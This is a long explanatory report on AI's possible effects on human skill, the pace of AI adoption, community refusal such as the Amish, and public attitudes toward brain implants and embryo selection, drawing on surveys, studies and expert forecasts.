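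Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which doctors' unaided detection rates held up after AI arrived, although doctors may improve over three years anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study.

Aviation has a longer history with automation. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that pilots mostly keep their manual flying skills when they use automation, but get worse at following what is happening, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. This is worrying for collaboration because people need those abilities when the machine goes wrong.

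### Does ChatGPT weaken the brain?

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, asked 54 people to write essays over four months while wearing EEG sensors, which record electrical activity through the scalp. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and in the first session 83 per cent of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. In a fourth session, 18 people swapped conditions. Those who went from ChatGPT to writing unaided still showed weaker connections in some frequency bands.

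The study does not show that ChatGPT damages people's ability to write or think. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the study would have needed about 159 participants for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The study ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without making clear how it corrected for the false positives that so many tests can produce. It also gave opposite directions for the same fourth-session result in different places. Weaker connections need not mean less thinking, since people might have changed strategy or paid attention to different things.

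A simpler explanation for the quotation result is that people find it hard to quote sentences they didn't write. That may be a reason not to let ChatGPT write an essay you need to remember, but it doesn't show that using ChatGPT makes you a worse writer. The fourth session comes closer to testing this, but the people who had always written unaided had already practiced that way for three sessions. On the study's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers call the work preliminary.

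### Do people learn less when AI helps them?

There is better evidence about learners, because several studies let people practise with AI and then tested them without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which about 1,000 students practised mathematics. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their marks by 48 per cent during practice but lowered them by 17 per cent in an exam without it.

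Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 mostly junior engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The AI group scored 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others, according to Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest in debugging (finding and fixing faults in code), a skill that programmers who rely on AI need to check its work. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had little commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. But the quiz came soon after the tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap would last.

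The largest study covers ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course. Rismanchian and colleagues compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27 per cent among college students and 31 per cent among high-school students, and hardly changed among ten-year-olds. There was no such drop in supervised placement tests, where students couldn't easily use AI.

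The students also seemed to remember less. In supervised tests, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would lower a success rate of 70 per cent to about 64 per cent. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 per cent.

This is good evidence that students were using AI, but weaker evidence that using it made them learn less. The researchers could not see who used a chatbot. The fall in supervised scores is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true effect could be very small. A general decline in reading would also hurt word problems more than graph problems, though it would not explain why unsupervised scores rose. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that sells ALEKS. Still, the result is consistent with the experiments and covers a much longer period.

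### Didn't people say the same about calculators?

Hardly anyone now thinks that literacy made people less intelligent, though Plato worried that writing would weaken their memories. Margondai and colleagues also cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' ability to calculate and solve problems.

A 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found that those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. Part of the explanation may be that people stop using computers when their memory begins to fail. The studies also covered technology in general, so they provide little evidence about whether someone who lets AI write every letter will remain good at writing. But they do count against the idea that relying on devices inevitably causes cognitive decline.

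AI might differ from earlier tools because it can do thinking that they left to people. Someone using a calculator to find out how much paint a room needs still has to know to work out the area of the walls, subtract the windows and divide by the coverage of a tin. With a chatbot, they only have to ask the question. A chatbot can also adapt to whatever the person finds difficult, unlike a notebook or a calculator. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with limited support so far. The same feature could make AI a much better teacher than a calculator, if people use it to understand the steps rather than skip them.

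### Which ways of using AI build skill?

In Shen and Tamkin's trial, engineers' quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent, according to InfoQ (2026). But the engineers chose how to use it, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn.

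Two other studies have the same problem:

- **Logic puzzles.** In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once they lost access to it. When help was cheaper, people asked for it more often.
- **Competitive programming.** *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025, looking for a pattern in their records that may indicate AI use. Users who showed more of the pattern generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those connected with two elite contests. Perhaps the best programmers use AI to practise better, or perhaps the contests, which test people without AI, filter out those who let it replace their practice.

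AI seems most likely to help when the learner still has to do the difficult part. Go professionals improved with programs that let them try a move and see what was wrong with it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than doctors who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, but the result makes sense because a trainee with AI still has to steer the instrument and can learn from each growth the AI points out.

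For students, this suggests attempting a problem first and then asking AI to explain any mistakes. This is slower than asking for the answer, so many students will be tempted to skip the attempt, especially if their marks depend on unsupervised homework.

### What would settle the question?

A good study would test people without AI repeatedly over a long period. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring how quickly a person's unaided performance changes:

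*drift* = (*Q*₂ − *Q*₁) ÷ (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Here *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the person's scores without AI at times *t*₁ and *t*₂. Someone who falls from 70 marks to 64 in two years has a drift of −3 marks a year. A negative drift counts as AI weakening the person.

This measure would miss much of the harm to beginners. A trainee who goes from 50 marks to 60 in a year with AI has a positive drift, but might have reached 70 without it. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that works without AI, and should assign people to the groups at random.

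Researchers should compare different ways of using AI, such as unlimited access and a version that makes people attempt the task first. After a year or more, all participants should spend a few weeks without AI. If their performance drops but recovers quickly, the cause is probably attention or habit, and if it doesn't recover, they have probably lost the skill.

The study should also check whether the skills people keep are useful when they work with the AI. In Di Santi and Florida's computer simulation, preventing all skill loss did not make the person and AI together better than the AI alone. Together they did better only after the researchers changed the model so that the person's skill could improve the joint result. The simulation has no human data, so it proves little about real workplaces, but it is a useful reminder that skilled reviewers add nothing if they approve the AI's work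 without checking it.

Until someone runs such a study, a decline in skill among beginners could be hard to notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI adoption mostly show how people use their existing skills, and show much less about whether anyone is gaining new ones. A law firm could become more productive every year while its senior lawyers, who trained without AI, correct the drafts. The firm might discover only when they retired that nobody else had learned to spot the mistakes.

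## Why might most lives change little?

People might use AI without living very differently, or hardly use it at all, for three separate reasons. AI might spread slowly through the economy, people might keep wanting much the same lives however capable it becomes, or whole communities might decide to do without it. Slow spread would only delay major change, but stable preferences or a successful refusal could limit it permanently.

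### Why might AI spread slowly?

The best-known case for slow change is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but over decades, because a more capable model has to get through four stages before it affects most people:

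- **Methods.** Researchers make AI more capable. Progress here can be very fast.
- **Applications.** Companies build products that work reliably outside the laboratory.
- **Adoption.** People and firms learn what the products are good for and change their habits.
- **Institutional change.** Organisations, professions and laws adapt, which can take decades. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century.

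Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, use programming as an example. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and eventually people might have software made just for them.

Turning a method into a product takes longest where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero mastered chess after only hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make them fairly safe before letting them gather experience on real roads. Tests can also mislead. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's predictions were partly based on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help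 in finding cases that doctors haven't yet spotted.

Electrification shows how long the later stages can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electricity did little for measured productivity. Many factory owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the whole factory around the production line. This meant new buildings, different training and more freedom for workers to make decisions. Steam was slow too. According to the IMF (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that its gains came only after 1830, some 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine.

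In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is spreading much more slowly than it seems to. Billions of people already own a device that can run a chatbot, which gives AI an advantage over electricity, but making a product available is only one step toward people using it. When people had to save up for a computer and then wait for a dial-up connection, they could put off deciding how to use the internet. AI seems to spread faster because people can try a new use for it the day they hear about it, but most of the time they decide not to.

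Software engineering is the hardest test of this view, since AI is most capable there and programmers adopted it early. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing. He divides their work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking it and being accountable for it. AI has reduced the time engineers spend writing code, and they now spend more time on the other two. This is good evidence against the prediction that programmers would lose their jobs as soon as AI could write code. It is weaker evidence about the next decade, because if change takes as long as Narayanan thinks, most of it is still to come.

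Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about AI that improves itself. The 2025 guide claimed that their argument would hold even if AI could do this, because many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology. In a footnote, they acknowledged that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. By July 2026 the exception was part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity such as self-improvement. He still thought that nothing a company achieved in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. The exception for self-improvement matters because the forecasts with the shortest timelines depend on AI speeding up its own development.

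### What do people who expect fast change reply?

One reply is that AI could become superintelligent before most firms have adopted it. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's account with *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress depends on repeated exchanges between research and everyday use. In *AI 2027*, the main user is the AI company itself, so slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals that still use fax machines, doesn't matter much. The superintelligence would still need factories, laboratories and people's cooperation to change the outside world, but it might be much better than people at getting them.

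In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can, including managing other AI systems. If AI lacks a skill, companies can pay people to record themselves using it and train the next model on the recordings. This is a serious answer to the claim that much of what workers know has never been written down, but it works less well for knowledge that firms won't share or skills that take years of trial and error to learn. theahura also says it is almost true by definition that no jobs would be left if AI did everything better, but this overlooks comparative advantage and customers who want a human.

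Another objection is that slow change can still be enormous. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI gradually replaces people in much of what they do, even if this takes decades. A transformation that took 30 years would be over well before today's 20-year-olds retire. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree, since they expect most jobs to change radically. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would be like, they said pretty much like 2025, but they declined to describe 2035 or 2045. Their argument therefore gives people a reason to expect little change over the next few years, but not over a lifetime.

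Two talks in autumn 2026 show how much informed people still disagree about AI. In *Import AI 477*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) told economists and bankers at an IMF meeting to expect significant, rapid change. He thinks the singularity is in its early stages. A month later, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026) told historians that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". Both could be right for now, because Clark was mainly describing what AI can do at the frontier of science, while Vinsel was mainly describing what people do with it.

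### How much do people use AI?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it took another year to reach 200 million. They thought the early rush came from curious people trying it out. Growth then picked up again, and by October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users. But that figure counts anyone who used ChatGPT even once in a week. Almost a year after OpenAI released its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day.

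Generative AI also took up little working time. About 40 per cent of American adults used it in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, an average of 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported in late 2025 that the share answering yes, weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11 per cent. That question covered only AI used to produce goods and services. The share of firms that reported using AI in any part of their business rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026.

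Based on those two numbers, half of firms will use AI by early 2031 if the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or by spring 2029 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Neither forecast shows how much they will use it.

Surveys that ask about both the adoption of AI and its effects find much more adoption than effect. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers 2,473 business owners who had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* covers employees, and PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* covers small firms.

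| Survey | How many use AI | How much difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| @IT, executives | 69% of firms | 89% saw no effect on productivity in three years |
| The Tribune, programme alumni | 86% of owners | 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations |
| MHL News, employees | Half of workers | 6% of users automated workflows with little human involvement |
| PYMNTS, small firms | 74% at least occasionally | 44% saw a positive financial effect, 27% none so far |

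The headline rates vary so much partly because the questions and samples differ. People who sign up for a business course may be keener than most to try new tools. The financial gains have been small on average. Executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had raised sales per employee by 0.29 per cent in three years, according to @IT.

Effects on jobs are easy to miss. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 per cent of owners using AI said it had not changed their workforce. But in the PYMNTS survey, 26 per cent of AI users had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off because of AI. For every firm that laid someone off, roughly four had decided not to hire. An owner who doesn't replace a retiring worker might reasonably answer that AI has not changed the workforce, even though there is one fewer job for young applicants.

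People who expect slow change think AI is at the same stage as electricity before owners rebuilt their factories. Those who expect fast change point to rising use. In the survey of executives, the average time they spent using AI rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. The share of AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey who applied it to financial analysis and planning rose from 18 to 42 per cent between 2024 and 2026.

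So far, the numbers fit both views, because even fast change would begin with many people using AI a little. A better test would be how long firms take to benefit from each new AI ability. If the delay stays at many years while AI gets much better, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right, but if it shrinks to months, electricity was a poor guide to AI.

### Do people's lives change when technology does?

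AI could spread quickly and still leave daily life much the same, because people would still want to sleep, eat, bring up children and see their friends. Time-use statistics give this idea some support. Economists Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis estimated that Americans gained only four or five hours of leisure a week on average between 1900 and 2005. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that the working week would fall to 15 hours within a century, but no rich country is close to that.

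The sociologist Joann Vanek found that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 55 in the 1960s, even though many households had acquired washing machines and vacuum cleaners in between. Families washed their clothes more often and expected cleaner homes. AI could have a similar effect on paperwork. If a report takes five minutes to write instead of an hour, a manager may ask for more reports.

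But averages can hide large changes in individual lives. Ramey and Francis found that average working hours among adults of prime working age hardly changed over the 20th century because women's paid work rose by about as much as men's fell. In 1900 only about one married American woman in 20 had a paid job, and by 2000 most did.

The argument fails badly for industrialisation. About a third of people in England and Wales lived in towns in 1801, and half did by 1851. Many of those who moved left seasonal work for fixed factory shifts. Around 40 per cent of American workers were in farming in 1900, but only about 2 per cent were a century later. Families also became much smaller. White American women had about seven children on average in 1800 and between three and four in 1900.

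Technology can change private life quickly too. The sociologist Michael Rosenfeld and his colleagues found that about 39 per cent of heterosexual American couples who met in 2017 had met online, which was almost unheard of in the early 1990s. The internet changed how people found partners, but AI may also change what kinds of relationships some people want. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions, and the harm that flattering chatbots have done to some users, surprised most observers. They also say that Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions about AI technology were remarkably accurate, while his predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong. That is a reason to distrust confident claims either way about whether daily life will change.

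In these examples, people's basic wants changed much less than their ways of meeting them. The most disruptive changes came when people had to earn their living differently. A retired couple with a secure pension could therefore live much as they do now even if AI took over most jobs. A 35-year-old with a mortgage probably couldn't, unless other income replaced the lost wages.

### Can a community refuse?

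The Amish, a Christian group who live mainly in the United States, are the best-known example of people who decline modern technology, though they accept some of it. Each church district, usually of 20 to 40 families, has its own unwritten rules, called the *Ordnung*, which members discuss twice a year before communion. When a new device appears, a few people may start using it while ministers and neighbours watch what happens. The district can then accept it, ban it or allow it with restrictions.

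The Amish judge a device mainly by what it would do to their community. Most Amish will ride in a car but not own one, because car owners could easily live and work far from their neighbours. Many districts ban a telephone in the house, where it might interrupt family life, but allow one in a shed that several families share. Most refuse electricity from the public grid, yet many use batteries or solar panels. A community with similar rules for AI might allow a clinic to use it for diagnosis but ban AI companions at home.

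The Amish population has grown quickly even though the Amish refuse technology. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimates that it rose from about 178,000 in North America in 2000 to 411,000 in 2025, doubling roughly every 21 years. Still, only about one American in 800 is Amish. Amish families are large, and about 85 per cent of the children join the church as adults. This growth shows that a community can keep its own members away from a technology, but very few outsiders join, so it doesn't show that many other people would want to live that way.

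The Amish also get a lot of help from the society around them. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the public pension system, which conflicted with their belief in looking after their own members. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents could take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. The police and courts protect Amish property, and the Amish can more easily remain pacifists because other people defend the country.

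The surrounding economy matters just as much. Amish families sell furniture and food to outsiders, buy tools from them and use their hospitals. Being different can even attract customers, and not only for the Amish. In the PYMNTS survey, 23 per cent of small firms said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. But handmade furniture keeps its value only if customers can afford it. The Amish also need land for their growing families, so a large rise in land prices would hurt them even if they never used a computer.

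Refusal is much harder without protection. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines that threatened their pay. The government sent thousands of soldiers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the factories kept their machines. The Luddites had a harder task than the Amish because they had to stop their employers from using the machines. An accountant today has the same problem, because avoiding AI at home won't stop her clients from replacing her with it.

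### What if AI systems do the adopting?

In the Persuasion interview, Yascha Mounk asked Narayanan about companies designed around AI from the start. Such a company would have few old habits to change, and if one AI manager learned a better way to run a warehouse, every copy could start using it the same day. This is still mostly hypothetical. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that only 18 per cent of the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey used agentic AI, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

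If AI systems did most of the work of adopting AI, the case for expecting it to spread slowly would be much weaker. Staff training and human habits would no longer hold firms back, although firms would still have to wait for building permits, machinery and medical trial results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to keep people in control mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. That reason would disappear if AI became more reliable without people than with them. Laws could still keep people in control, but only while governments were able and willing to enforce them.

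Communities could keep refusing to use AI, but they would depend even more on protection. Even if the Amish never used AI, an AI-run company could outbid them for farmland, or sell furniture so cheaply that fewer people bought theirs.

The argument that people's wants stay much the same holds up best, because it doesn't depend on who adopts AI. A family could still eat together, argue about bedtime and visit grandparents on Sundays even if AI ran every company they bought from. But they would need an income, and they might have little influence over whoever provided it.

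## Would people accept augmentation, and what do experts expect?

Most people would decide about augmentation for themselves, unlike the Amish, who decide together whether to accept a device. In surveys, most Americans say they would refuse a brain chip, though many say they would choose an embryo partly for its expected abilities. Those answers could change if an implant clearly worked and people's colleagues started getting one.

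### What do people say about brain chips?

The most detailed survey is Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, from 2021. Pew asked Americans about surgically implanted chips that would let healthy people process information far more quickly and accurately. 20 per cent would want one, and 78 per cent would not. 56 per cent thought widespread use would be bad for society, and 13 per cent thought it would be good.

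Fortune (2022) reported that 78 per cent of a sample of 10,260 adults "oppose" brain chips. That overstates the result, because people can refuse a brain chip for themselves without objecting to other people having one.

The same people strongly supported implants for patients:

| Use of a brain implant | In favour |
|---|---|
| Helping paralysed people move | 77% |
| Treating mental decline in old age | 64% |
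| Turning thoughts into text | 32% |
| Searching the internet by thought | 25% |

Part of the objection is to surgery and loss of control. Some 53 per cent said chips would be more acceptable if doctors could implant them without surgery, and 59 per cent if people could turn the effects on and off. Surgery worries people even when the purpose is medical. Shen and Lázaro-Muñoz (2025) asked 1,052 Americans about four technologies for treating brain disorders, and respondents rated deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, as the most invasive and risky. An ultrasound device like the one Merge Labs is planning might therefore meet less resistance, but it would probably need gene therapy, which people might dislike just as much as surgery.

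Better engineering would be less likely to overcome other objections. In the 2021 survey, 63 per cent said brain chips for healthy people would be "meddling with nature" and cross a line, and the figure rose to 81 per cent among highly religious people. Only 24 per cent thought the chips would lead to better decisions. Good trial results might persuade people who doubt the benefits, but probably not those who think the idea itself is wrong.

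There is little sign that people are becoming keener. In 2016, the Pew Research Center found that 32 per cent of Americans would want a brain enhancement, compared with 20 per cent in the later survey. The wording may partly explain the fall, because the 2016 question promised "a much improved ability to concentrate" as well as faster processing. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and Neuralink's first implant in a person. In 2024, after that operation, YouGov found that 20 per cent of people across 17 countries and territories would consider a brain chip, which is a weaker commitment than wanting one. Men (25 per cent) were more willing than women (15 per cent).

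The newest figures come from Switzerland, where Frascaria, Festic and Latzer (2026), in *Evolving User Profiles and Adoption of Cyborg Technologies*, surveyed about 1,000 people in 2023 and a similar number in 2025. They asked about non-medical implants, brain-computer interfaces and wearable devices as a single category. The share with a strong intention to start using any of them was 2.4 per cent in 2023 and 2.0 per cent in 2025. Most people did not answer that question because they had never heard of the technologies. Among those who had heard of them but did not use them, the share fell from about 12 to 8 per cent.

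The share of Swiss respondents who said they already used such devices rose from 5 to 9 per cent. This is weak evidence that people are accepting implants, because the devices include wearables, which need no surgery, and some respondents counted their pacemakers.

### Do people feel differently about choosing their children's genes?

Americans also distinguish between treatment and enhancement for future children. In a 2018 survey of 2,537 adults, Pew Research Center's *Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies* found that 72 per cent accepted editing to treat a serious disease the baby would have at birth. A majority said that editing to make a baby more intelligent would take the technology too far.

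In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing*, Renner, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 2,517 Americans in October 2025 about germline editing, which makes genetic changes that descendants inherit. About 48 per cent agreed that humanity should not have this power, 31 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. Respondents had just read that germline editing could treat diseases and enhance traits, so their answers apply to both uses together.

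People object less to embryo selection, though their answers depend heavily on the question. A survey led by Harvard Medical School researchers found that about three quarters of American adults supported screening embryos for disease risk, while only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. In August 2026, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues reported in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* that over half of their American sample would test for non-medical traits. They asked about avoiding low intelligence, whereas earlier surveys asked about selecting for high intelligence. Avoiding a disadvantage may sound more like medicine, even though parents would use the same genetic score in both cases.

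Their study also compared whether people want information about embryos with how they use it. One group of 735 Americans said whether they would test embryos for four attributes. Another 732 saw information about pairs of embryos and chose between them. The last column, from the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, shows how much an above-average risk lowered an embryo's chance of being chosen.

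| Attribute | Would test for it | Fall in chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

People were less willing to test embryos for low IQ than for heart disease, but once they had the result, many avoided the embryo predicted to have a low IQ. A survey of 623 people in China found a similar pattern. If clinics started including IQ scores in standard reports, parents who would never have asked for the scores might use them. But the choices were hypothetical, and the study presented every prediction in the same clear format, which made IQ scores look more reliable than they are.

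Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos*, gave people a more realistic idea of the benefit. In January 2022, they asked 6,823 Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and could use a free, safe service to raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. On average, people said they were 43 per cent likely to select an embryo for this purpose, 34 per cent likely to edit one and 69 per cent likely to send the child on a free test-preparation course. Interest was higher among people under 35, who are the most likely to become parents.

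These figures probably overstate demand in the near future, because IVF is expensive and unpleasant and most parents don't need it. But 38 per cent thought they would be more likely than not to choose an embryo this way, even though the benefit in the question was small.

### Would competition override people's reluctance?

The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that people will refuse brain chips for a while, as they did smartphones, and then give in. He predicted that a colleague will get one first and that the advantages will be too hard to compete with, according to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2026).

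Game theory can show when this would happen. Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for a promotion worth $100,000. If neither has an implant, or both do, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one has an implant, that person's chance rises to 90 per cent. Both consider the surgery and its risks as bad as losing $30,000. The table shows what each can expect on average.

| | Ben has no implant | Ben gets an implant |
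|---|---|---|
| **Ana has no implant** | Ana $50,000, Ben $50,000 | Ana $10,000, Ben $60,000 |
| **Ana gets an implant** | Ana $60,000, Ben $10,000 | Ana $20,000, Ben $20,000 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana expects to be $10,000 better off with an implant, and Ben expects the same whatever Ana does. So both get one, and each ends up with $20,000 instead of $50,000. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each act in their own interest and both end up worse off.

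The pressure works only if:

(*p* − ½) × *V* > *r*

Here *p* is the chance of winning for the only person with an implant, *V* is the value of the prize and *r* is the cost of the surgery and its risks. With a $100,000 prize and a $30,000 cost, the implant has to raise the chance of winning above 80 per cent. Today's implants are slower than a keyboard for a healthy person, so they would not raise it nearly that high.

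The example also assumes that the implants only help people take the prize from each other. If the implants made Ana and Ben much better at their jobs, their employer might pay them both more, and both could be glad they had the surgery. In the 2021 survey, 62 per cent of Americans thought widespread brain chips would probably or definitely make people more productive.

AI could weaken the pressure to get augmented by reducing what people have to compete for. If AI can do most of the job and the promotion is worth only $50,000, an implant raises the expected winnings by $20,000, less than the surgery costs. Ana and Ben would then have no reason to get implants, even though they were falling further behind AI. So competition would push people towards augmentation mainly while augmented people could still do valuable work that AI could not.

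Meyer and colleagues tested one form of social pressure by telling some people that nine in ten parents in their position used the service, and others that only one in ten did. The higher number raised people's stated likelihood of using embryo selection by 5 points and gene editing by 4. This is a small effect for such a large difference, but reading a figure in a survey puts less pressure on people than watching other people's children get ahead. In the 2021 survey, though, 60 per cent of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became common. In Switzerland, worry about pressure to adopt stayed the same between 2023 and 2025, while most other worries about the technologies eased.

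### When have people given in before?

Professional cycling is a clear case of competition leading to widespread enhancement. Blood doping and the hormone EPO gave riders a large advantage, a few seconds could decide a career, and for years tests missed most of the cheats. When Lance Armstrong lost his seven Tour de France titles in 2012, cycling's governing body left them vacant. Several riders who had finished behind him had also been linked to doping.

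Prescription stimulants have spread much less among students. Sean McCabe and colleagues surveyed students at 119 American colleges in 2001 and found that about 4 per cent had taken stimulants non-medically in the past year. Use was higher at colleges that were harder to get into, so competition may have mattered, but most students at every college didn't use them. The pills also offer a much smaller advantage than EPO, since they do little for general intelligence.

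IVF, by contrast, spread because it gave people a child they badly wanted, and a healthy baby was convincing evidence that it worked. Nobody needed it to compete with their neighbours. Meyer and colleagues cite a 1969 poll in which most Americans objected to IVF. In 1978, a month after the first IVF baby was born, more than 60 per cent supported it and said they would consider using it.

Opinion about implants might change as quickly as it did about IVF if a healthy person got one and clearly became better at thinking. But IVF treated a medical problem, while implants for healthy people would have to win over customers who can already manage without them. Frascaria and colleagues point to Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, as a consumer product that failed because people were unsure what it was for, disliked how it looked and worried about privacy, even though it was easier to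 remove than an implant would be.

### What does the law allow?

A ban can get Ana and Ben out of their dilemma if the authorities can enforce it. Sports organisations have a big advantage here because they can test athletes and exclude those who cheat. A government that banned an enhancement would have to stop its citizens from getting it abroad, and might worry that a rival country would gain from allowing it.

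The strictest laws cover genetic changes that would be inherited. Meyer and colleagues report that about 70 countries do not permit germline editing. In countries that have ratified it, the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention allows changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and prohibits any attempt to change the genes of that person's descendants. Most countries' rules on embryo selection distinguish between medical and non-medical uses, according to the University of Oxford. The United States mostly leaves the choice to parents and clinics, so companies there can sell predicted IQ scores for embryos.

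Some American campaigners want this to change. *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025), from the conservative think tank EPPC, proposes banning or restricting the sale of tests that predict an embryo's intelligence or appearance. In its survey of 1,100 people, four in five had at least some concerns about how people might use embryo screening. But people with some concerns don't necessarily want a ban, and many of them might still use a test if it were available.

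The main legal barrier to implants is having to show that a device is safe and effective for its intended use. Neuralink's trial in people with ALS will provide little evidence on whether brain surgery is worthwhile for healthy people. American doctors can generally use an approved device for other purposes, so a few healthy people might get implants before any company is allowed to market them for enhancement. In the 2021 survey, 83 per cent of Americans said brain chips for healthy people should meet a higher standard than other medical devices.

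Some people, such as the technology analyst Ray Wang (2026), also claim a "right to be purely human without mods". Wang expects the rich to get smarter and stronger while others struggle to compete. He cites no law that creates such a right, but existing laws protect part of it. Adults can usually refuse surgery, and some American states ban employers from requiring workers to have implanted chips.

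These protections would not help Ben much to compete with Ana. An employer who could not require an implant might still promote whoever did the best work, and that could be someone with an implant. To protect Ben fully, the law would have to stop employers from rewarding abilities that came from an implant. Such a law would be hard to enforce if the implant was invisible, and customers might object if the law led to worse service. A right to refuse would also not help an embryo, because its parents make the choice.

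### What do experts expect?

Elon University in North Carolina regularly asks experts how technology will change people's lives. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, report answers from 386 experts, collected between December 2025 and February 2026:

- 82 per cent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and society within ten years, and another 13 per cent expected this in 20 to 30 years.
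- 56 per cent thought that AI would then influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions.
- 45 per cent thought people would be only a little resilient or not at all resilient to the change, while about half thought they would be somewhat to very resilient.

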